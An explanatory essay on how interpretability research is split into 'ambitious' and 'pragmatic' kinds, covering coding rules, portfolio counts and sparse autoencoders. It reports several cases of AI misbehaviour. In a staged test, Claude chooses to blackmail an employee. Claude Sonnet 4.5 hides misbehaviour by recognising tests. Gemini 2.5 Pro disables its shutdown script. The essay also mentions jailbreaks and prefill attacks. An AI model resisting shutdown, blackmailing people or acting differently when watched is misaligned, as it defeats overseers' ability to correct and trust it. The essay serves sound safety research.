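# Classifying interpretability research as ambitious or pragmatic, and what it does to counts of the field

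## Interpretability research, the two labels, and why people count them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining the model's internal computations. It is needed because nobody writes out the rules by which a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers a question. Instead, developers feed a flexible neural network enormous amounts of data and adjust it slightly, over and over, so that its outputs come closer to the ones they want. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that the finished network is in one sense open to view, because anyone with access can read its parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Researchers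 still lack an account of what those numbers mean.

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that works with these internals, though researchers dispute exactly where it begins and ends. It is young, and the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, estimated that it had grown over five years from "probably a handful of people" to potentially hundreds. They work at companies, nonprofits and universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved questions, had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT, among others.

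### Circuits, probes, steering vectors and features

A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out some computation. Nanda studied the parameters of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that training had produced an unexpected algorithm that used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. In effect, the network turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

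A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Nanda's team tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. The model often complied, but a probe that read an earlier stage of the computation could still detect that the request was harmful. Wiblin quoted a detection rate of 99.9%. Nanda said the figure was technically true but would probably impress people more than it should, and that attackers had not yet had much opportunity to try to defeat such probes.

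Many probes rely on directions. Astral Codex Ten's lay guide to the field's methods, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network is processing thoughts of cats. Those three numbers define a "cat direction", and a probe measures how closely the current activations line up with it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to change what the model does. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which a staged scenario gave Claude the chance to blackmail an employee. Adding a "desperation" vector made blackmail more likely, and adding a "calm" one made the model more likely to accept its situation.

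A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. In one early example, from a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons, a feature seemed to represent God. Closer inspection showed that features like this were less specific than their names. The God feature might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

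Different research programmes share these tools. One researcher might collect autoencoder features in the hope of eventually mapping a whole model, while another might use the same features to find out why a particular model cheated on a particular test. The labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic" are meant to capture roughly this difference in purpose.

### Two posts from December 2025

The labels are now common largely because of two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced on 1 December that the Google DeepMind team had given up its long-held aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most intellectual work, turns out well.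 Under their procedure, researchers choose a goal for future systems and then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the goal. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in some later AI, researchers can plant a known aim in a current model and see whether colleagues who were not told about it can find it. They should first try methods that take little effort, including reading the model's written reasoning. The team gave two main reasons for the change: models had recently begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests, and the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own, had been disappointing. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was improving sparse autoencoders by metrics whose meaning was unclear. The announcement describes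 ambitious work as "one bet among several" and does not call for it to stop.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made the opposite case on 5 December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compared this to giving a programmer a proper debugger in place of scattered print statements, because a debugger reveals wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know about. Gao also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on unfamiliar future systems if people know why it works now. Gao answered the complaint that such research lacks feedback by pointing to demanding tests, in which researchers replace a model's real activations with ones simulated from their explanation and check whether the model still performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which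 in Gao's view leaves plenty of room to measure progress. As evidence of progress, Gao compared a circuit from 2022 with recent OpenAI circuits. The 2022 circuit took more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each (over 1,500 channels) to account for one simple behaviour, while the recent ones account for behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite like for like, because OpenAI trained new models to be easier to interpret, and that full understanding might be impossible.

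Researchers disagree about how far off it is. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda is not convinced that this leads to a complete understanding. He suggested that a neuron that responds to pointed objects might still play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that responds to socks.

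The contrast between the two posts caught on quickly. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared on 18 December 2025, already treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as the sides of a debate, and argues that both miss something. But the posts don't justify classifying all of OpenAI's interpretability staff as ambitious and all of Google DeepMind's as pragmatic. Gao thanked Nanda for comments on a draft, and added under the post that it was a personal opinion which might not represent OpenAI's interpretability team. Nanda and colleagues reported disagreement within their own team over how much room to leave for research driven by curiosity.

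A third company made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long focused mainly on fully explaining how models work, had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Announcements like this one raise the question of how much of the field as a whole is now on each side.

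### What a portfolio count is

A portfolio count estimates how papers, people or money are divided among kinds of research. The term comes from investment, where a portfolio is everything an investor holds, and the balance among the holdings matters as much as any single one. For interpretability, the count would give the share of the field that is ambitious, the share that is pragmatic, and the remainder.

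The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Papers are easy to find but vary enormously in how much work they take. Counting people gets closer to measuring effort, but many researchers divide their time, so surveys often convert headcounts into full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. Teams are convenient to count because they publish statements of purpose, but this method treats everyone on a team alike. Grants show what funders intended to support, but they leave out most of the work that AI companies pay for themselves.

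Counting people and counting papers can give different impressions of a category's size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts the number of people doing this kind of work at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. The survey's list of interpretability categories, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, gives the same category three papers, against 12 for data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Pragmatic interpretability looks like a small part of the field by papers, but 30 to 60 full-time researchers are a sizeable group in a field that may number in the hundreds. One of the three works in the entry is the DeepMind team's announcement, which is mainly an argument about how to do research.

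Funders, training programmes and individual researchers can all use such figures. A funder with money for one more grant may want to know which approach has less support. Training programmes face a similar choice when they pick mentors and projects. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, produced several of the projects that Nanda and colleagues use as examples, and a change in its mix of mentors can alter what a whole intake learns to do. Researchers face the same choice on a smaller scale when they pick their next project. Much of the advice in this debate is explicitly about where the next person should go rather than what everyone should do. Nanda and colleagues, for example, recommend more pragmatism "on the margin". Such advice depends partly on a belief about where people are working now.

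### Coding

Researchers have to sort items into categories before they can count how many are in each. Social scientists call this step coding, which is unrelated to programming. It comes from content analysis, a family of methods for turning texts into data. A researcher studying how newspapers cover crime, for example, first decides on the unit (an article, a headline, a paragraph) and writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for awkward cases. Coders then read the items and assign each one to a category. Usually at least two of them code some of the same items independently, because if they often disagree, the totals may reflect the coders more than the newspapers.

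The same procedure works for interpretability research. The items might be abstracts, project descriptions or grant records, and the categories might be "ambitious", "pragmatic", "applied", "both" and "neither". The real objective of applied interpretability is a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse. The codebook has to specify whether the coder classifies items by stated aim, method or result, and whether an item may go into more than one category. The coder may be a person or, increasingly, a language model working from written instructions.

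These choices would matter little if nearly every paper were clearly ambitious or clearly pragmatic. Suppose that, of 100 papers, 30 are clearly ambitious, 30 are clearly pragmatic and 40 have elements of both. Counting every mixed paper as ambitious would make the field 70% ambitious, while counting them all as pragmatic would make it 30% ambitious, based on the same papers.

### A project with several possible columns

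One project shows how the difficulty arises. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which check whether a model acts against what its developers intend. By Nanda and colleagues' account, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A small team under Jack Lindsey then used a steering vector. As Nanda described the method, researchers take the difference between the model's activations on a prompt meaning "you're in a test" and on one meaning "you are talking to a real user", and subtract that difference while the model runs. When the team suppressed this "I am being tested" direction, misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that even then the model was at least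 as aligned as earlier Claude models.

The team worked on the model's internals and helped with a safety problem without seeking a full understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues present the project as a good example of pragmatic research, so "pragmatic" is the obvious label, but a coder could defend others. Auditing a product about to go on sale is a present-day use, which suggests "applied", although the DeepMind team values the project mainly as practice for suppressing test-awareness in future models. A coder classifying whole teams in the autumn of 2025 would probably have chosen "ambitious", since Lindsey described full understanding as still the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team.

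The steering project arguably does not belong in the count. Nanda and colleagues define interpretability as work that seeks to understand or explain a model's behaviour. Because the project's purpose was control, they class it as a use of model internals that is not interpretability. But Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published account of the model and its testing, lists the work under the heading "White-box interpretability investigations".

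Two people following sensible rules can classify the same interpretability project differently, and many projects present this problem. A reader who sees a figure for the balance between ambitious and pragmatic work therefore needs to ask how much it would change if someone else had classified the projects, and whether that change would be large enough to alter any conclusion about which research to fund or what a newcomer should work on.

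## What "ambitious" and "pragmatic" mean, and the separate questions they mix

The two labels are defined in different ways. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defines ambitious work by its goal, which is "to fully understand how neural networks work". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines pragmatic work more by its procedure. Researchers try to solve problems that lie directly on the path to AGI going well, choose among them by comparative advantage, and measure progress by results on proxy tasks.

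A project can have that destination and follow that procedure, or do neither. Each definition also includes something a coder can't determine from a paper. Gao admits the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding", and comparative advantage depends on who does the work. The DeepMind team thinks steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited interpretability researchers because they already knew how to manipulate a model's internals. The same experiment run by a group without that skill would have fitted the definition less well, though the paper might have been identical.

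### Five questions

People who call a project ambitious or pragmatic are usually answering several questions at once. At least five of these questions affect how projects are counted: what the research is ultimately for, how researchers test their progress, what kind of method they use, which models they study, and how soon they expect the work to be useful.

The DeepMind team's goal is no longer complete reverse-engineering. The team thinks networks contain some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics on which the field has made little progress. It is willing to ignore those heuristics or bound their effects, which someone who wants full understanding can't do. A forum post from January 2026, *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, argues that the deeper problem is that the field has never agreed on what would count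 as success, although people treat the dispute as one about methods.

How to test progress is a separate question. Ambitious researchers often test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it actually produces the behaviour. Gao's group at OpenAI replaces every component outside the proposed circuit with its average activation and checks whether the model still performs the task. Averaging over all the pretraining text, instead of only over examples of the task, makes the test slightly stricter. It is still weaker than causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The DeepMind team now distrusts a related measure, approximation error, which is the gap between a model's real activations and a simplified reconstruction of them. An error of zero would be wonderful but seems unrealistic,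 and nobody knows what a smaller non-zero error implies about the reconstruction's usefulness. The team prefers proxy tasks, and judges a task by whether success on it would persuade you that you had moved closer to the real goal.

The team's own example of its method, trying the easy thing first, is an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence. After that the model always complied, and the team never needed to look inside it. Ambitious projects tend to use much more elaborate methods, such as OpenAI's training of special models for its sparse circuits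 work.

The two sides also differ over which models to study. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists settings in which open-ended exploration is likely to turn up something useful, and leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately trained to have some worrying property. The team thinks these are so artificial that a researcher may study quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that projects on them can be great, but wants a more convincing case first. Gao thinks small models are the natural place to start, because a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

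The two sides' timelines are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives more weight to the next two to five because AGI might arrive that soon. A commenter defending ambitious work under Gao's post proposed calling a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a goal as ambitious as Gao's, something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wants to reach it before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

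One label isn't enough, because the answers to these questions don't always go together. On all five questions, OpenAI's sparse circuits work is close to ambitious and the Sonnet steering project is close to pragmatic, but the work in the table below is mixed.

| Work | Questions with an "ambitious" answer | Questions with a "pragmatic" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | Goal, test, method, payoff | Model (frontier) |
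| DeepMind's later tests of sparse autoencoders | Goal, method, payoff | Test (proxy tasks) |
| A classifier for personal data built on a sparse autoencoder | Method (complex) | Goal, test, payoff |
| The hidden-goal auditing game | Model (artificial), payoff (future systems) | Goal, test |

Each row shows that any question in the middle column can have a different answer from any question in the right-hand column. Together, the four rows show this for all ten possible pairs of questions.

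Gao counts circuit tracing as an approach to ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. The DeepMind team took up autoencoders hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation, but learned most about them from practical tests. In one, classifiers built on autoencoder features generally didn't hold up better on unfamiliar data. The team cites the personal-data classifier by Nguyen and colleagues as a partial exception, because autoencoders seemed to help with that practical task, though not when the data were only in English.

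The auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which players hunt for an aim planted in a model, was the earlier example of a proxy task. The DeepMind team thinks it is a good one even though the model is artificial, but points out a flaw. The players' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a few of the winning approaches amounted to a sophisticated search. A coder could dispute individual cells of the table, especially those about payoff, which researchers seldom state. Still, only a very contrived reading would make any of these four projects ambitious or pragmatic on every question.

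### Work that fits both labels or neither

Neither side claims that the classes exclude each other. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team writes that researchers can combine a pragmatic approach with ambitious reverse-engineering if they can show they are finding true and important things. The team would also be delighted if reverse-engineering produced a complicated method that verifiably worked on an important proxy task. It notes that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the auditing game does. Often it is enough to use an explanation to make and check a falsifiable prediction, such as that a particular small change to the prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

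Gao says ambitious work gets good empirical feedback, which is the advantage pragmatists most often claim for their own work. He compares it to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced very quickly although nobody can define AGI precisely. A codebook that defines pragmatic work as "research with empirical feedback" would therefore include Gao's own programme, at least as he describes it. He does think researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because their results will probably look no more impressive than last year's. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

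Some critics doubt that projects can keep both aims for long. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that interpretability work has to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever beat those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. It advises researchers to commit to one aim. This claim about incentives could be right even though projects with both aims exist. If it is, some projects that begin with both aims will have only one by the time they are published, and someone classifying projects from grant proposals will find more with both aims than someone classifying them from papers.

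A larger problem for counts is the work that fits neither label. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, responded to the DeepMind post at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides his lab's research goals into three. One is adversarial, to catch a model whose internal knowledge differs from what it tells people, and he considers this the most pragmatic. Another, which he thinks is the most important and too rare, is to expand human understanding, for example by teaching people things that an AI has learned and no human knew. The third is scientific and concerns questions such as what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that researchers have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

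Bau's examples of scientific work include Meng and colleagues' 2022 study, which located factual associations inside a GPT model and edited them, and a 2025 study by Feucht and colleagues of how models represent meaning independently of any particular language. Research like this doesn't need a proxy task connected to AGI, and it doesn't need to explain a whole network either. Bau's defence of it is that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. (A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the passage.)

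A project that starts from curiosity can still count as pragmatic. The DeepMind team has a category of exploratory projects in which researchers follow their interests for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task to validate what they found. The team says the Sonnet steering work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Bau's scientific work differs because he thinks it would be worth doing even if no one ever found such a task.

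This residual class may be very large. Nanda and colleagues believe that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven basic science over a pragmatic approach. They consider ambitious reverse-engineering something more specific, and find it hard to tell how much of it happens. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but they are well placed to judge. A survey that counts all non-pragmatic work as "ambitious" could therefore report that full reverse-engineering dominates interpretability even if only a minority of researchers are attempting it.

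### Looking inside, and seeking to understand

The pragmatic turn also changed which work belongs in the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* separates two properties that people tend to treat as one. Work is "mechanistic" if it uses a model's internals, and "interpretability" if its goal is to explain the model's behaviour. The two properties give four combinations, shown here with examples from the post.

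| | Seeks to understand or explain | Has another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability: finding features that track whether a model knows about a person or place | "Model internals": steering Sonnet 4.5, probes that detect misuse |
| Does not use internals | Black-box interpretability: explaining Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Standard machine learning |

The team's old scope was "mechanistic AND interpretability", the top left cell alone. Its new scope is "mechanistic OR interpretability", which adds the cell to the right and the cell below and leaves out only standard machine learning. The team justifies the change mostly by the track record of the two new cells. Reading a model's written reasoning has proved very useful, as have prefill attacks, in which a researcher forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets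 it continue. The team no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying it from outside.

*EIS II*, an earlier essay on what interpretability is, had already argued for the wider scope. It held that any valid insight should count as interpretability if it helps people learn something about a model or do something with it, and that insisting on mechanisms makes the concept arbitrary. The DeepMind team says its new programme is not mechanistic interpretability, but doesn't think the distinction matters much.

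The choice between the AND rule and the OR rule greatly affects a count. Suppose a field has 60 projects. Twenty are ambitious, and all of those use internals to seek understanding. Of the 40 pragmatic ones, 10 do the same, 15 use internals only for control or monitoring, and 15 explain behaviour without looking inside. Under the AND rule the field has 30 projects, and two-thirds of them are ambitious. Under the OR rule it has 60, and one-third are. No project's label changes, but the AND rule excludes most of the pragmatic work, because pragmatists advise using whatever works, and that often isn't using internals to seek understanding.

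Even the narrow rule is hard to apply consistently. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the word "mechanistic", one of which refers to a cultural movement and has little to do with technique.

### Why pragmatic does not mean applied

The DeepMind team distinguishes pragmatic interpretability from applied interpretability, and so does Nanda in the talk that followed the post. Applied work succeeds if it accomplishes a present-day task, such as monitoring for people misusing a chatbot, whereas pragmatic work uses the task only as a proxy, so a high score can mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a model that was deceiving people strategically.

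The same piece of engineering can be pragmatic or applied, depending on its purpose. The team names monitoring for near-term misuse as its typical case of applied work, yet it also lists probes for misuse among the safety techniques within its new, wider scope. Building such a probe is pragmatic if the purpose is to learn how well probes will work on later, more dangerous models, and applied if the purpose is to protect a product. The paper could be nearly identical in both cases, and many projects will have both purposes.

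Ambitious and pragmatic work may also be getting harder to tell apart. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team now focuses more on getting its work into production. Once a safety team's technique is in a product, it has a present-day use, whatever the team's reasons for developing it.

Merging the two classes, as a coder might reasonably do at this point, would overstate how much effort is going into preparing for future models, because the merged class would include monitors whose makers never meant them to reveal anything about future systems. Merging could also make the trend misleading. AI companies have commercial reasons to build better monitors, and if they hired fifty people to do it, the merged count for pragmatic interpretability would jump even if the number of people working on proxy tasks for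 AGI had stayed the same. A funder might then conclude that work on proxy tasks no longer needed support.

### If full understanding is out of reach

A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises the more basic question of whether the ambitious class has a stable definition. The commenter offers Gao progressively weaker goals. The first is full understanding, in the sense that some particular person can answer any question about an AI system without delegating the work to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is extremely detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold it all.

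Perhaps, then, the person only needs to answer any one question, given plenty of time to look up the relevant parts. The commenter replies that a perfect answer still depends on the whole system, because one has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. The remaining option is to give up on perfection and look for heuristic arguments that are much more reliable than anything the pragmatic approaches can offer. The commenter was once more optimistic about this but now thinks networks make it hard in practice. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable a component to study it, other components compensate, which obscures what the disabled one did. The commenter also asks why ambitious researchers' work shouldn't be called pragmatic if they have lowered their goal this far.

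This complaint is more about the label and how people argue for it than about the research. The same commenter likes most of the ambitious agendas, wants them in the portfolio, and thinks many of them are more likely to apply to very different AI systems in the future.

In *I Can See Everything*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes Nick Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neuron-level units in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function. Zvi thinks the work is important but warns against comparing that figure directly with Cammarata's 1.7% from 2023. If the estimate holds up, researchers would have a description of most parts of a fairly large network, but Nanda's objection about neurons firing in combination would still apply. Whether a project with this aim counts as ambitious depends on which of the commenter's definitions the coder uses.

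Another commenter on Gao's post made probably the best case for keeping the word "ambitious". Many pragmatic approaches to safety find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. A model under this pressure may learn to hide the signal instead of dropping the behaviour, which limits how useful the approach can be. Deeper understanding should have more potential, because it would let researchers find and correct the cause of the problem, and it might be harder for a model to evade. On this view, a project's ambition depends on how far the line of work could go if it succeeded, judged over something like the ten years mentioned earlier, and the project doesn't have to promise a complete account of anything.

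I find no flaw in this as a reason to fund the research, but it is an awkward rule for coding.

The coder has to forecast what a method might achieve in a decade, and two people who agree on every fact about a project can disagree about the forecast. The rule also makes the class depend on the coder's optimism, since a sceptic who thinks a line of work can achieve little could not call it ambitious.

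### The older distinction between basic and applied research

Statisticians faced a similar problem long ago. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments use to classify and measure spending on research and development, defines basic research as work done primarily to acquire new knowledge, without any particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but primarily for a specific practical aim. The manual also recognises an intermediate category, "oriented" basic research, which is done in the expectation that a broad base of knowledge will help to solve present or future problems.

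The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that two separate questions should replace the single line from basic to applied research. The questions are whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom sought understanding without much thought of use. Thomas Edison wanted working products and had little interest in the deeper science. Louis Pasteur pursued both understanding and use. His studies of fermentation and disease founded much of microbiology and addressed practical problems faced by brewers, farmers and doctors.

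Some interpretability research is easy to classify under this scheme. Bau's scientific work fits Bohr's category, and the Sonnet steering project is close to Edison's. The scheme also explains why a coder who asks only "is this basic or applied?" will have trouble classifying a project that is both.

Stokes's scheme does little to separate ambitious from pragmatic work, because both sides have a use in view. Gao and Amodei both want full understanding partly for the sake of safety, which puts their work in Pasteur's quadrant or, in Frascati's terms, in oriented basic research. The auditing game also belongs in Pasteur's quadrant if finding a model's hidden goal counts as fundamental understanding. Gao and the DeepMind team differ on how complete an explanation has to be and what evidence shows that it is any good, and Stokes's axes measure neither. DeepMind's own table shares Stokes's axis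 for understanding, but its other axis is whether researchers use a model's internals, which concerns method, while Stokes's other axis concerns use.

The comparison also fails because "use" means something different in each case. Pasteur could check whether a brewer's beer still spoiled. Pragmatic researchers are trying to be useful on AI systems that don't exist yet, so they can only check their results on a substitute and argue that it resembles those systems. Two people classifying a project may therefore agree about what it did but disagree about whether its proxy task is relevant to AGI, and so about whether the project is pragmatic.

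## Sparse autoencoder research under different coding rules

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of coding rules because researchers have used them for nearly every purpose described so far. The DeepMind team adopted SAEs as a route to full understanding and later judged them by their performance on proxy tasks, while researchers at Anthropic now use them to examine worrying behaviour in Claude. A paper's use of an SAE is therefore weak evidence for how to classify it.

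### How a sparse autoencoder works

In Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, each layer's activation is a list of 2,304 numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely have one clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have numbers. It does so by giving each feature its own direction, and the overlap between directions does little harm because only a few features are present at once. Researchers train an SAE to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation x as

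x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b + e

Each d is a feature's direction, which stays the same for every input. Each z is the strength of that feature in this activation. The strengths are never negative, and nearly all are zero. The b is a constant offset, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, or 32 for every number in the activation, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

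One half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates the strengths from the activation. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = (squared length of e) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part of the training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using features, with a weight set by λ. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second part and keeps only the K strongest features. Neither version measures whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that directions which reproduce activations accurately and sparsely will be the model's real concepts.

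An example shows the trade-off. Suppose each activation is two numbers, the offset is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Here are three ways to describe the activation (1.2, 1.7).

| Description | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss if λ = 0.2 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.030 |
| 2C + 0.1B | 0 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.021 |
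| 1.2A + 1.7B | 0 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.029 |

With the higher sparsity penalty, C alone is the best of the three descriptions, although it leaves a small error. With the lower penalty, adding a little of B is better. Two of the descriptions are exact but use different features, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

The features have no labels after training, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. To check the answer, they can have a model mark which texts contain the proposed concept and compare its marks with the feature's activity on the same texts.

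### SAEs as a route to full understanding

Neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes networks hard to understand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to get past this obstacle by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the directions that superposition predicts. In an early progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. If this had gone as hoped, researchers could have turned any activation into a short list of named concepts, and the rest of reverse-engineering would have become much easier.

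Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers mostly judged progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced activations with a given number of active features. Explained variance, a common score, is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one no better than always guessing the average activation. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied how to allocate computing power to larger SAEs, while acknowledging that they had no gold-standard measure of an SAE's quality.

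Two studies from 2026 suggest that this was a serious gap. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and about 20 active features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common ones.

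The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some component at random values or kept it close to them. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. If the usual scores measured learning, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the partly random ones.

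Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific problem. In many models, a few enormous values make most of the variation in activations lie along a single direction, so an SAE that reproduces this direction explains almost all the variance however badly it reconstructs the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Many combinations of features reproduce the dominant direction equally well, as in the table above, so SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in another training run.

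Delisle and Tan largely corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, but only 44–68% of all features did. Anyone who hopes SAEs will reveal a model's one true set of concepts would want the second figure to be much higher.

In a footnote to its December 2025 announcement, the DeepMind team says that SAEs have far too much approximation error to count as reverse-engineering, and that they concern representations rather than mechanisms. A coder who accepted this would remove most SAE research from the ambitious category.

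The footnote's point about mechanisms is a better reason to exclude a paper than its point about error. The error shows that SAEs have not achieved reverse-engineering, but Gao defines ambitious work by its goal, so failed attempts still count. Since every existing method fails Gao's strictest tests, a coder who excluded work for being inaccurate would have almost nothing left to call ambitious. A list of the concepts present in an activation, however, doesn't explain how the network computes with them, and a codebook could reasonably require some account of that computation.

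Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, now disputes superposition. In passages that Zvi quotes, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for it. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. The mixture looked arbitrary until he asked what the pictures had in common and saw that the neuron detects V shapes. Zvi reports that reactions ranged from delight to indifference, and that many interpretability researchers, including Gao, called the work merely fine. If Cammarata is right, people who want full understanding could study neurons directly and would need SAEs less. "Uses an SAE" would then become a less reliable sign of ambition each year.

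### SAEs as a tool for particular problems

SAEs have also helped researchers with narrower aims. Players in the auditing game used them to help find the planted goal. Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish people and places a model knows about from ones it doesn't, and steering with those features could change whether the model said it didn't know an answer. The DeepMind team finds this result interesting because the search for the features did not involve refusals to answer.

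Other researchers use SAEs to study what fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has changed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains an SAE on the original model, picks the feature with the highest average activity on a set of prompts, and measures the same feature after alignment training. Using the same SAE for both models makes the measurements comparable, but that SAE may have no feature for something the alignment training created. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison across a set of models, in which auditors link a difference between models to particular features and then intervene on those features to test the link.

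For any of this, SAEs have to be better than the alternatives at something, but they don't have to give a complete or even very accurate description of a model.

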